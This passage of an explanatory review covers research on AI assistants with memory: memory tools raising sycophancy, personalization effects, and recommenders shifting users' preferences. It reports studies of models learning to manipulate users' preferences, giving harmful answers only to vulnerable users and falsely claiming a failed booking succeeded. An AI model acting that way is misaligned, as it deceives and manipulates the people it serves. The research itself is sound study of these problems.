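Five models answered each question alone, after the full conversation, and with memories that one of three commercial systems had extracted from it. Let $y^0$ be the answer to the question alone, $y$ the answer with context, $\hat y$ the correct answer and $y^*$ the wrong answer that the user's belief favours. Bensal and colleagues define sycophancy as

$$P(y = y^* \mid y^0 = \hat y),$$

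the share of initially correct answers that switch to the user's error. The table gives the results for the moral dilemmas.

| Model | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

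The paper's headline figure, a 25-fold increase, is Claude Sonnet 4.6's rise from 1.6% to 40.2%. The multiple is so large partly because the starting rate is so low. Kimi K2.5's rate rose by more percentage points but only quadrupled.

One of the science conversations shows how a memory could cause this. The user says that adenine, one of the building blocks of DNA, pairs with uracil in both DNA and RNA. The assistant replies that adenine pairs with uracil only in RNA, and with thymine in DNA. The user doesn't quite accept the correction, and the assistant explains it again.

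Next, the memory system turns the conversation into short notes. Bensal and colleagues say that Mem0 and MemOS draw mainly on the user's messages. Such a system might write "User believes adenine pairs with uracil in DNA and RNA". The note accurately records the user's belief but leaves out the assistant's replies. When the user later asks what adenine pairs with in DNA, the software places the note above the question in a list of available memories. The model then receives the belief without the assistant's correction, which appears several times in the full conversation.

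A capable model has probably learned enough biology that the note won't change its answer. The risk is greater when the model's answer is less certain. This may be why Bensal and colleagues found no meaningful effect on mathematics problems that the models nearly always solved.

Several of their tests support this explanation. When the assistant in the original conversation challenged the user's moral belief instead of endorsing it, sycophancy with Mem0 fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. With Zep, which also stores the messages themselves, it fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user accepted the correction and restated the right view, sycophancy with Mem0 dropped to 6.9%, presumably because the correction was now in the user's own words.

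Bensal and colleagues attribute the problem to "lossy compression", but shortening alone doesn't seem to cause it. When they replaced the notes with summaries of various lengths, they found no significant relationship between length and sycophancy. The choice of what to leave out seems to matter more than the amount left out. The label also matters, since sycophancy on the moral dilemmas was 21.4% when the prompt presented the full conversation as a set of memories, compared with 12.6% under a minimal prompt.

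Memory can also help when the user is right. In another version, the user held the correct view. Of the moral questions that the model had first answered wrongly, it answered 86.7% correctly with Mem0.

The moral results depend on which answers the benchmark treats as correct. In one dilemma, a bully demands lunch money from everyone in a room. The benchmark counts standing up to him as correct and running away as wrong. The user says it is safer to walk away, as many parents would. The assistant is supposed to correct this, but it agrees that walking away reduces the immediate risk and suggests telling an adult afterwards. A model that later chooses running away may be following sensible advice from the conversation.

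The answers to the science questions are less open to dispute, and there the effect looks small. The published sycophancy rates for these questions conflict with the formula. Whenever an assistant switches to the user's error, it abandons a correct answer, so the sycophancy rate can't exceed the abandonment rate. But for GPT-5.2 with Mem0, the paper reports 6.9% sycophancy and 5.1% abandonment. The abandonment figures are easier to trust, and they rise from 2.9% with the full conversation to between 4.3% and 5.2% with the memory systems. Reported sycophancy was slightly lower than with the full conversation in one of the 15 science comparisons, MiniMax 2.5 with MemOS.

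### Keeping both sides of the conversation

Bensal and colleagues tested three ways to reduce sycophancy in Mem0, which started with a rate of 41.0% on the moral dilemmas. They also measured how well each version recalled facts from long conversations, because a memory system that retained nothing would avoid sycophancy too.

Adding a warning that memories may reflect opinions or misconceptions reduced sycophancy to 26.5%. The researchers rejected the warning as a general solution because accuracy on the recall test fell from 73.6% to 72.6%. The reduction in sycophancy seems worth a one-point loss in accuracy, especially as scores varied by about half a point between runs.

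Sycophancy fell to 20.3% and recall rose to 75.2% when Mem0 was made to treat the assistant's messages as the user's so that it would store them too. This is a workaround, and a careless implementation could later attribute the assistant's words to the user.

The best results came from replacing the notes with a prose summary that recorded who had said what, which gave 12.8% sycophancy and 75.7% recall. That sycophancy rate is still about twice GPT-5.2's rate with the full conversation. The summaries also can't reconcile new information with old. If the woman took up cooking in March, a summary from January would still describe her as someone who never cooks.

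In MIST, each memory comes from a single conversation about the same subject as the question. A real assistant would have notes from hundreds of conversations and might not retrieve the relevant one. The results may also become outdated quickly, as Bensal and colleagues acknowledge, because they ran the tests in March 2026 on commercial services that can change at any time.

### When knowing the user makes a model less compliant

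*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) distinguishes how warmly a model responds from whether it adopts the user's beliefs. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models the same requests with and without an invented description of the user, covering details such as age, education and personality. Another model compared the two answers, so a result of 50% means the description made no difference.

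On requests for personal advice, the answer written with the description was more validating in 65.8% of comparisons and more hedged in 70.0%. But it more readily accepted the user's framing of the problem in only 26.8%. Eight of the nine models challenged the framing more when they had the description. On moral dilemmas from Reddit, the models again became warmer but did not change how they assigned blame.

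The pattern was different in debates. Each exchange began with an argument for an assigned position, and the user said only that they strongly agreed or disagreed with it. In 70.4% of comparisons, models were more open to the user's opinion with the description than without it. The user gave no reasons, so the models were responding to who the user was.

Kelley and Riedl attribute these results to the model's role. They argue that information about the user helps an adviser diagnose the problem but gives a debating partner more reason to avoid conflict. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the role while keeping the task the same. The advice and debate tasks also differ in subject, format and what the judge measured.

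It is also unclear whether the challenges to users' framing were good ones. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so a model that traced someone's problem to their personality was relying on traits unrelated to the person who wrote the question. Similarly, if the woman asks how to make her evenings less stressful, an assistant could question her framing by telling her that the real issue is her lack of discipline, even though her takeaway orders are weak evidence of that.

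Kelley and Riedl's result for blame seems to conflict with that of Jain and colleagues, who found that profiles made three of five models much less likely to fault the user in similar dilemmas. The instructions may partly explain the difference. Kelley and Riedl did not tell the models how to use the description, while Jain and colleagues told them to respond in line with the user's personality. If this explanation is right, developers could reduce sycophancy by changing the instruction and keeping the profile. The two studies' findings on irrelevant text also differ. It had no effect in Kelley and Riedl's debates, but Kelley and Riedl tested this on only one model.

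In a further experiment, Kelley and Riedl had one model defend a position for ten rounds against another that kept objecting. They used debate topics and 250 scenarios in which a person's long-term goal conflicts with what they would prefer now, such as someone who wants to avoid injury but likes extreme workouts. The defending model gave way more often as the objections continued. A description of the person did not significantly increase how often it gave way, but objections based on the person's own (invented) experience did, in both the debates and the scenarios.

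The same pressure could lead the assistant to give up on the woman's wish to cook. If it suggests a simple recipe and she replies that she has been on her feet for ten hours, that is a personal reason to go back to suggesting the takeaway. It is also a good one, and an assistant that kept pressing the recipe would be stubborn. The experiment counts every move towards the immediate preference as a move away from the goal, so it can't distinguish an assistant that has learned something about her evening from one that gives in to anyone who persists.

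## Do people's tastes narrow or change as a result?

Recommendations change what people choose and how they rate it, but there is much less evidence that they cause lasting changes in what people want. In a large trial on Spotify, personalised suggestions narrowed what people listened to, but the effect faded soon after the trial ended. In experiments that imitated YouTube, slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched but barely changed their opinions. These studies were too short to detect a slow change in tastes, since the Spotify trial lasted two weeks and the YouTube viewing lasted about 23 minutes. Slow change is still worth looking for, because in theory a system trained to win approval over a long period can win more of it by changing what its user wants.

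### Why changing the user can pay

A recommender can raise engagement by finding items that suit the user, or by changing the user's preferences so that the available items suit them better. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why changing preferences can work: some preferences are easier to satisfy because the catalogue contains more content for them, and a strong preference for one kind of content may produce more engagement than a mild one.

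The woman who orders takeaway on weeknights accepts nearly every takeaway the assistant suggests, but whether she accepts a recipe depends on how late she gets home and what is in the fridge. An assistant rewarded for the number of suggestions she accepts over a year would therefore score best if she stopped caring about cooking. It could encourage this without planning to, because reinforcement learning would make it use remarks like "you deserve a night off" more often if they led her to accept more suggestions in later weeks.

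Carroll and colleagues tested this incentive in a simulation. They represented each user's preferences as an angle and started everyone near 130°. They made users' choices more predictable near 80° and especially near 270°, so that a recommender could get more engagement from users with those preferences. The simulated users tended to adopt preferences that suited what they expected the system to show them.

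A recommender trained for long-run engagement moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. A recommender that considered only the next choice moved them in the same direction, but less. It had no incentive to change users' tastes, but its suggestions still changed them, as in the simulated feedback loops of Jiang and colleagues.

The researchers chose a setting in which users would change and the system would benefit from changing them. Their result therefore shows that a learning system can find and use such an opportunity, but not that the opportunity exists on real platforms.

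### Measuring a shift and penalising it

Carroll and colleagues propose that designers estimate these shifts before releasing a recommender. They train a model on records of what earlier users saw and chose. The model predicts each user's next preferences, and an assumed rule converts those into a predicted choice. The goal of training is for this prediction to match what the user chose. Designers can then use the model to simulate how users would respond to a new recommender. The recommender offers a list, the simulated user picks something, and the model updates its estimate of that user's preferences.

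To judge the result, designers need a baseline for how the user's preferences might acceptably have developed. Carroll and colleagues use two. The first assumes that the user's initial preferences stay the same. The second, which they call natural preference shifts, is how preferences would develop if the user saw random recommendations.

As in the model of Kalimeris and colleagues, $u_t$ stands for the user's preferences at time $t$, $x_t$ for the item the user picks, and $x_t^\top u_t$ for the item's value to the user. If $u_t^{\text{ref}}$ stands for the reference preferences, the distance between the two courses is

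$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{ref}}\right].$$

The penalty compares how much the user likes the chosen items now with how much they would have liked the same items under the reference course. It discourages recommenders that do well only when judged by preferences they have produced.

Suppose the woman's preferences have moved towards takeaway after a year of suggestions, and the assistant must choose between suggesting a takeaway and suggesting a recipe. The numbers in this example are invented.

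| Preferences used to score the suggestion | Takeaway | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Her current preferences | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Her preferences a year ago | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Her preferences under the natural course | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.7 |

An assistant that looks only at her current preferences will favor the takeaway by a wide margin. One that weights the three scores equally, as Carroll and colleagues did in their experiments, will narrowly favor the recipe. Equal weighting is the same as taking the current score and subtracting a third of each distance.

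The next table gives the simulation's results. The researchers trained and tested the recommenders using the simulated users' true preferences, which designers of a real system could not observe.

| Preferences used to score the chosen items | Short-sighted recommender | Long-run recommender | Long-run recommender with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user held at each step | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
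| Those the user began with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender without a penalty scores best in the first row, the only row that resembles ordinary engagement data. But its choices had slightly negative value when judged by the preferences users started with.

The penalty cut the engagement score by about 30%, to below that of the short-sighted recommender, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. A company might well hesitate to accept that loss. The penalised recommender's good scores in the other two rows are unsurprising, since its training objective included both measures.

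Estimating preferences with the learned model ranked the recommenders correctly but understated how far the unpenalised one had moved its users. Under random-recommendation preferences, its estimated score was 2.05, while its true score was −1.09.

It is also debatable whether the user would want either reference course. Someone shown random items is still seeing a system's suggestions, and random dinners are a poor stand-in for the woman's life without an assistant. Initial preferences can be worse, because if the assistant introduced her to lentils and she came to love them, a score based on her old preferences would penalize the lentils. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences static, and they present the reference courses as cautious defaults.

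### Whose preferences should count?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food because of her health. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. In one version, developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health worked better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling satisfied. She now approves of the assistant's influence, although it would have horrified her at the start.

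Most reinforcement learning assumes a single reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues instead give the user a different reward function $R_\theta$ for each state of mind $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change $\theta$. Over $H$ steps, the total reward is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ is the system's action. The total depends on which $\theta$ does the scoring, and nothing in the mathematics says which one should.

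In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them but would want more if he came to believe them. If the system scores each step by what Bob wants at the time, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100. The total is 0 after two steps and 100 after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

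Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

A shorter planning horizon removes some of these incentives but leaves others. Clickbait, for example, gets an immediate click but loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans only for the short term will keep serving it. A system that plans further ahead can learn to stop. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

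They then compare eight objectives that a system could have.

| Objective | Preferences that score each action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the user holds at that moment | Rewards changing the user early and benefiting later |
| Final reward | Those the user holds at the end | Ignores everything the user wanted before |
| Initial reward | Those the user held at the start | Can lock the user into old preferences |
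| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the user improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, provided they develop as they would without the system | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Still permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
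| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has judged correct | Requires somebody to make that judgement |
| ParetoUD | Every set the user could come to have | May permit nothing except inaction |

Designing a system to satisfy its user's initial preferences seems the safest choice, because it then gains nothing by creating new ones that are easier to satisfy. But if a therapy chatbot learned what a user wanted while he still endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking, it would keep encouraging them when he might otherwise have started to question them. Asking him again every few months might not help, because he could repeat the preferences that the chatbot had preserved.

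Judging outcomes by a user's initial preferences can also lead a system to change the user. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he hates it once he is one. A system that scores everything by his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

The last objective in the table avoids choosing between the user's possible selves. It first requires that each of them prefer the system's policy $\pi$ to a policy of doing nothing, or at least be indifferent:

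$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \geq \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

where $\mathrm{EU}_\theta$ is the expected total reward as scored by $\theta$. Among the policies that pass, it then looks for one that can't be improved for one self without making things worse for another. The woman as she is and the woman who has given up on cooking might both welcome a 15-minute recipe on a free Sunday. They would probably disagree about an assistant that encouraged her to cook every night. The more the possible selves disagree, the less the system can do.

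Each of the eight objectives could therefore either allow unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. Carroll and colleagues still think acceptable assistants may be possible, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

### An early test with language models

Language models can also learn to influence the people who rate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small open model on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model learned to give harmful answers when those users rewarded them. When only 2% of users would reward such answers, it learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

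One of their cases comes close to preference shift. The model had to book a trip with a tool that didn't work, and users tended to give poor ratings when it admitted the error. After training, the model sometimes falsely claimed that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes suggested that the trip might not be a good idea. The second response could avoid a poor rating by changing what the user wanted.

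These experiments used an earlier generation of models. Language models also simulated the users, and the researchers picked situations where they expected trouble. The results show that the incentive can affect a language model's advice, but they don't estimate how often it affects today's assistants. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is better evidence that approval ratings can affect a released product, though it doesn't show that anyone's tastes changed.

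### Ratings that follow the prediction

Experiments with people give some support to the idea that preferences can change. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) ran three laboratory experiments to test whether people's ratings of something they had just seen moved towards the rating a system had predicted for them, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

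An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, describes the designs. In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. The episode lasted just under 24 minutes, and none of them had seen it before. Most also saw a rating, presented as a recommender's prediction for them, that the researchers had randomly set to either 1.5 or 4.5 on a five-point scale. Some people saw the prediction before the episode and others afterwards, and some read that the recommender was still in early development. A control group of 29 saw no prediction.

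The second experiment used a working recommender and shifted its predictions up or down. The third used jokes and varied the size of the shift for each person. Across the experiments, people's ratings moved towards the predictions, and larger distortions had proportionately larger effects. The effect also depended on how reliable the system seemed, which suggests that people were treating the prediction as information rather than just repeating a number.

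People rated each item immediately, so the experiments can't show whether the influence lasted. The ratings also can't show whether people's enjoyment changed or only the scores they gave. Someone who sees a prediction of 4.5 may enjoy the episode more, or may enjoy it no more than they otherwise would but feel that three stars would be harsh.

Either way, the new rating goes back into the user model and makes the recommender look more accurate than it is. If a person would have given the episode 3 but gives it 3.5 after seeing a prediction of 4.5, the measured error falls from 1.5 to 1. An assistant that introduces a dinner with "you'll love this one" might similarly affect what the woman says about it afterwards.

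### Narrower listening on Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, reports an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, the app's home page showed them a row of ten podcasts called "Podcasts to Try". For a randomly chosen group of 405,401, an algorithm picked the podcasts based mainly on each person's music history. The others saw the podcasts most popular with people of the same gender, age group and country.

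Personalisation increased the number of people who tried a podcast by 36% and the average number of plays per user by 29%. The whole increase in plays came from people who would not otherwise have started listening. Those who would have listened with or without personalisation played slightly fewer podcasts.

Holtz and colleagues used entropy to measure the variety of podcast categories that each person played, as Tan and colleagues did for the variety of assistants' answers. Among people who played at least one podcast, entropy was 11.5% lower with personalised suggestions. Personalisation also changed who listened, which could make that comparison misleading. But Holtz and colleagues estimated almost the same reduction, 11.3%, for people who would have listened under either condition.

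Entropy for plays that began on the home page was 17.7% lower. For plays that began elsewhere in the app, such as in a search, it was only 3.3% lower. This smaller drop suggests that the recommendations slightly affected what people looked for on their own. But someone who discovers a podcast on the home page might search for its next episode, which would narrow their searches without any change in taste.

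Some of the measured narrowing may also come from how Spotify labelled its podcasts. If a show had several category labels, Holtz and colleagues divided each play equally among them. A person who played one episode therefore had an entropy of 1.39 if the show had four labels, but 0 if it had only one. They couldn't tell how much of the narrowing arose because personalised suggestions led people to shows with fewer labels.

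The researchers then followed users until mid-July. The differences in listening and variety shrank quickly after the experiment, and some disappeared, which they interpret as people returning to the listening habits they would otherwise have had. That is encouraging, but the experiment tested a brief influence on beginners. Spotify stopped showing the row to each user once they played or followed any podcast, and these users had no podcast habits to reinforce. An assistant that has suggested the same takeaway for a year is influencing someone with an established habit, and it doesn't stop after she accepts once.

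Holtz and colleagues also describe earlier research on Spotify, which found that users whose listening became more varied over time had moved away from recommended music and towards music they chose themselves. This is consistent with recommendations narrowing what people hear, but people who already want more variety may also be more likely to choose their own music.

### Opinions after watching slanted videos

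In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured opinions as well as choices. They built a YouTube-like site with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in the United States.

In three of the experiments, participants answered questions about their opinions and returned about a week later to watch up to five videos. After each video, they chose the next from four recommendations. For one group, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched. For the other group, the recommendations were evenly split. Participants answered the same questions again immediately after watching.

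The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Random clicking would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so the selection of videos on offer accounts for much of this effect.

Opinions hardly moved. Liu and colleagues scored them from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and nearly all the differences between the groups were too small to distinguish from zero. The two exceptions were both in an experiment on the minimum wage. Conservatives who saw slanted recommendations ended up 0.03 points more conservative than those who saw balanced ones. Moderates whose first video was conservative ended up 0.05 points more conservative.

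A fourth experiment gave participants a fixed sequence of videos instead of letting them choose. The videos either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on opinions. Moderates did respond slightly to whether the sequence was liberal or conservative, which suggests that the experiment could detect persuasion.

The null results are informative because the first three experiments were large enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.02 to 0.04. Participants also watched for an average of 23 minutes, much longer than in many experiments that do find persuasion. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of comparable studies in one journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds.

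The experiments can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or effects on a small group of especially susceptible people. The recommendations came from YouTube, but they didn't adapt to each participant's viewing history. People also tend to have settled views about gun control. The woman's interest in cooking is much less established, so it might be easier to change.

### Why the findings seem to disagree

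Much of the apparent disagreement arises because studies measure different things, and several measure only what people are shown. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) describes a long-run study that found a film recommender offered people a slightly narrower range of content, and a study of Google News that found no strong evidence of a filter bubble. Audits of YouTube also conflict. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), one found a filter bubble that was especially pronounced for right-leaning users, while another found that the algorithm favoured mainstream and politically neutral channels. None of these findings shows whether users' tastes changed.

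Narrower consumption doesn't imply a change in taste either. Researchers can tell the difference by seeing what people do when the missing options are available again. Spotify's users largely went back to their earlier patterns, which suggests that the recommendations had mostly changed what was easy to find.

Broader consumption, too, can apparently leave opinions unchanged. Liu and colleagues cite a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

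Short trials can miss a slow drift, although small effects don't necessarily add up. Suppose that each session with a recommender moves someone's opinion by $e$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and that a share $\rho$ of the accumulated change remains when the next session begins. After $n$ sessions, the total change is

$$e\left(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \dots + \rho^{n-1}\right).$$

If $e$ is 0.002, the experiments by Liu and colleagues would almost certainly have missed it. The table shows what would happen over 100 sessions.

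| Share of the change that remains | Change after 1 session | Change after 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 98% | 0.002 | 0.087 |
| 100% | 0.002 | 0.200 |

If half the change from each session fades before the next, the total never exceeds 0.004, and even a lifetime of viewing would hardly matter. If all of it remains, 100 sessions move the person a fifth of the way along the scale. A survey taken immediately after one session can't distinguish these cases. When people talk to an assistant several times a day, the effect of one conversation has little time to fade before the next.

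Studies can also disagree because one reports on individuals and another on the whole population. Holtz and colleagues illustrate this "diversity paradox" with four users who each consume one item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender leads all of them to consume A and B, each person's consumption becomes more varied, but no one consumes C or D anymore. On Spotify, by contrast, each listener's podcasts covered a narrower range, while listeners became 6% more different from one another by the researchers' measure.

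Holtz and colleagues compare their result with those of two other field experiments. Claussen and colleagues also found that personalisation made individuals' consumption less varied. Lee and Hosanagar found that a recommender left individual variety unchanged or slightly higher, while consumption as a whole became more concentrated. The experiments differed in their algorithms, settings and measures. Lee and Hosanagar looked at how sales were spread over products, while Holtz and colleagues looked at categories. Individual variety is the relevant measure for someone worried about their own habits.

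None of these experiments with people involved an assistant that remembers its user. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of students' conversations with a chatbot, but used them to study changes in the model's answers rather than in the students. The results from recommenders may not apply to an assistant with memory, partly because it can argue for its suggestions and may remember habits the user has since dropped.

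Liu and colleagues describe a study in which automated accounts imitated people with a history of watching extremist videos. When the accounts switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations quickly stopped reflecting the earlier history. An assistant working from an out-of-date summary might adjust much more slowly. If it kept suggesting takeaways after the woman had started cooking, it could weaken her new preference before it became a habit.

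## What should the assistant aim at, and how could anyone tell whether it succeeds?

An assistant that advises someone for months should aim to recommend what that person would choose after thinking it through with the relevant information. Nobody can observe this choice directly, so the assistant has to estimate it, and advice based on a bad estimate can seem good for a long time. Developers can test the assistant's estimates by giving some users new information, asking the same questions again weeks later, and comparing users who have memory on with those who have it off.

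### Four possible targets

When the woman asks on a Sunday what she might eat this week, the best answer depends on which of her preferences the assistant is trying to satisfy.

| Target | Question about the woman | Likely suggestion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted choice | What will she accept? | Her usual takeaway | Counts whatever she does as what she wants |
| Stated preference | What does she say she wants? | A recipe if she answers on Sunday, perhaps the usual if she answers on Tuesday night | Changes with the question and the moment |
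| Ideal preference | What does she wish she wanted? | Recipes for most of the week | Easily leaves out what the ideal would cost her |
| Considered judgement | What would she choose after weighing the relevant facts? | Perhaps one recipe and several takeaways | Nobody can observe it |

Her remark that she would like to cook more could belong in more than one row. She may have been stating a preference about dinner, which a few good recipes would satisfy, or expressing an ideal, such as wanting to be someone who likes cooking.

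The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. The woman might want takeaway and also want to want it less. Frankfurt pointed out that people don't always want to act on the desires they wish they had. In his example, a doctor who treats drug addicts wants to feel their craving so he can understand them, but he doesn't want to take the drug. Similarly, the woman could wish she enjoyed cooking without wanting to spend her evenings on it.

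*Large Language Models … Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) defines considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. For the woman, this would mean knowing what a month of takeaways costs and how long a simple recipe takes, and not having to decide at nine on a Tuesday. She might then choose to cook on Sundays, or keep ordering takeaway every weeknight and be content with that. Considered judgement is a better target than ideal preference because it leaves both outcomes open.

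### The gap between a choice and a considered choice

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, express this target in a simple formula. Let $X$ stand for a person's preferences and circumstances, and $D(X)$ for the choice they make. $D^*(X)$ is the choice they would make if they had all the information they could feasibly get at the time, fully understood the situation and thought carefully. The person's error is then

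$$\varepsilon(X) = D(X) - D^*(X).$$

Common approaches to people's choices make different assumptions about this error:

- **Revealed preference** assumes that the error is zero, or small enough to leave alone.
- **Nudging**, which changes how people encounter their options without removing any, assumes that everyone errs in the same direction, or at least that people do so on average.
- **Recommenders** assume that errors average out to zero once the system has accounted for the features of the person and the choice.

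Suppose the woman cooks no dinners in a typical week but would cook two on reflection, so her error is −2. Her neighbour cooks four out of a sense of duty and would also cook two on reflection, so his error is +2. Someone who trusted revealed preference would leave them both alone. A nudge that added two dinners each would correct her error but double his. A recommender that treated them as similar would learn their average of two, which happens to be right for both.

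That result depends on their errors cancelling out. If the neighbour also cooked nothing because he got home late, the recommender would learn that people like them don't cook. An assistant that learns mainly from one person's history is even more vulnerable to this problem, since the same error may have caused hundreds of her orders.

Ludwig and colleagues call $D^*$ the person's reflective equilibrium, a term they borrow from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for moral reasoning. In Rawls's method, the woman might start with the principle that she ought to cook, then notice that she doesn't regret ordering in after a ten-hour day. She might settle on a principle that fits both, such as cooking when she has the evening free.

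Ludwig and colleagues care more about what a person chooses than about how they reach the choice. They consider a choice to be at reflective equilibrium if it matches what careful thought would have produced, even if the person relied mostly on an algorithm to make it. The choice remains sound even if later events or a change in the person's tastes make it look worse.

Letting an algorithm decide saves effort, but it can cause problems when the person doesn't know what it has decided. Ludwig and colleagues describe an employee who doesn't notice that their employer has enrolled them in a savings plan. The employee then has less money each month and may borrow to cover the difference. If an assistant replaced two takeaways with boxes of ingredients without telling the woman, she might end up with food she has no time to cook. There may also be no single $D^*$ to find, because careful thought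 could lead her to different answers depending on which facts she considered first.

Their model of good help is Save More Tomorrow, a retirement savings programme. In its first trial, 286 of 315 employees accepted an offer of help from an investment consultant. The consultant's software usually recommended the largest contribution the plan allowed, but he had noticed that the average worker given this advice did nothing. He therefore asked each person how much more they were willing to save, and suggested an increase of no more than 5% unless they volunteered more. Of those who met him, 28% raised their savings immediately, 56% committed to an increase at their next pay rise and 16% made no increase.

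The consultant helped people settle on a realistic plan, and the automatic increases then carried it out. An assistant could similarly ask the woman, on a quiet Sunday, how often she would like to cook. If she said once a week, it could add the ingredients for one dinner to her shopping and leave the other evenings as they are.

Workers in the trial welcomed the help, but the figures don't show that they chose what they would have chosen on reflection. People may agree to save more from their next pay rise because it suits their priorities, or just because it is easy to agree to a sacrifice that comes later. Ludwig and colleagues point out that extra retirement savings might come from money for visiting ageing parents, or might lead to credit card debt. The woman would also have to give up something to spend an hour cooking, and the assistant is unlikely to know what.

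### What happened when a recommender aimed at ideals

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) compared recommendations based on what people wanted with those based on what they wished they wanted. The researchers first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 news articles, and how likely they were to read each one now or save it for later. They then used these ratings of 42 articles to train models to predict how much a person would actually and ideally want to read each of the other ten.

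In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 articles and received a recommendation for one of the remaining ten. The researchers randomly assigned each person an article that matched their predicted actual preferences, one that matched their predicted ideal preferences, or one picked at random. Both kinds of personalised recommendation did better than random ones on every measure. The table compares the two personalised kinds for the 2,504 people whose actual and ideal recommendations would have differed. Scores are out of 7 unless the table gives another unit.

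| Measure | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt that their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would pay for the service each month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People got less enjoyment from the articles that matched their ideals, but felt better off for having read them. The other recommender would have scored higher on a measure of engagement.

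Participants could accept the recommended article or take a random one from the ten. Among those whose recommendation matched their predicted ideals, 60% chose the random article. The researchers had everyone read the recommended article anyway, and the main benefits did not differ reliably between people who had chosen it and people who hadn't. On a real service, people who turned the article down wouldn't have read it or received those benefits.

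Reading an unwanted article may have affected later choices. Among people who had turned down their recommendation, those with an ideal article rated themselves 0.27 points more likely to read similar articles in future. If this holds for dinners, a recipe that the woman tries reluctantly could make her more willing to try another. But the researchers hadn't predicted this result, and there was only borderline evidence that the effect differed between people who turned their article down and people who chose it.

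The comparison may also make the ideal recommender look better than it is. In the training data, its picks scored 14.8 points higher out of 100 on ideal preference than the actual recommender's picks. The actual recommender's picks led by only 4.4 points on actual preference, so it was not much better at finding what people wanted to read. A platform with years of data on each user could probably do better. The researchers also selected the ten articles by the size of the gap between people's actual and ideal ratings, and the gaps are probably smaller for most everyday content.

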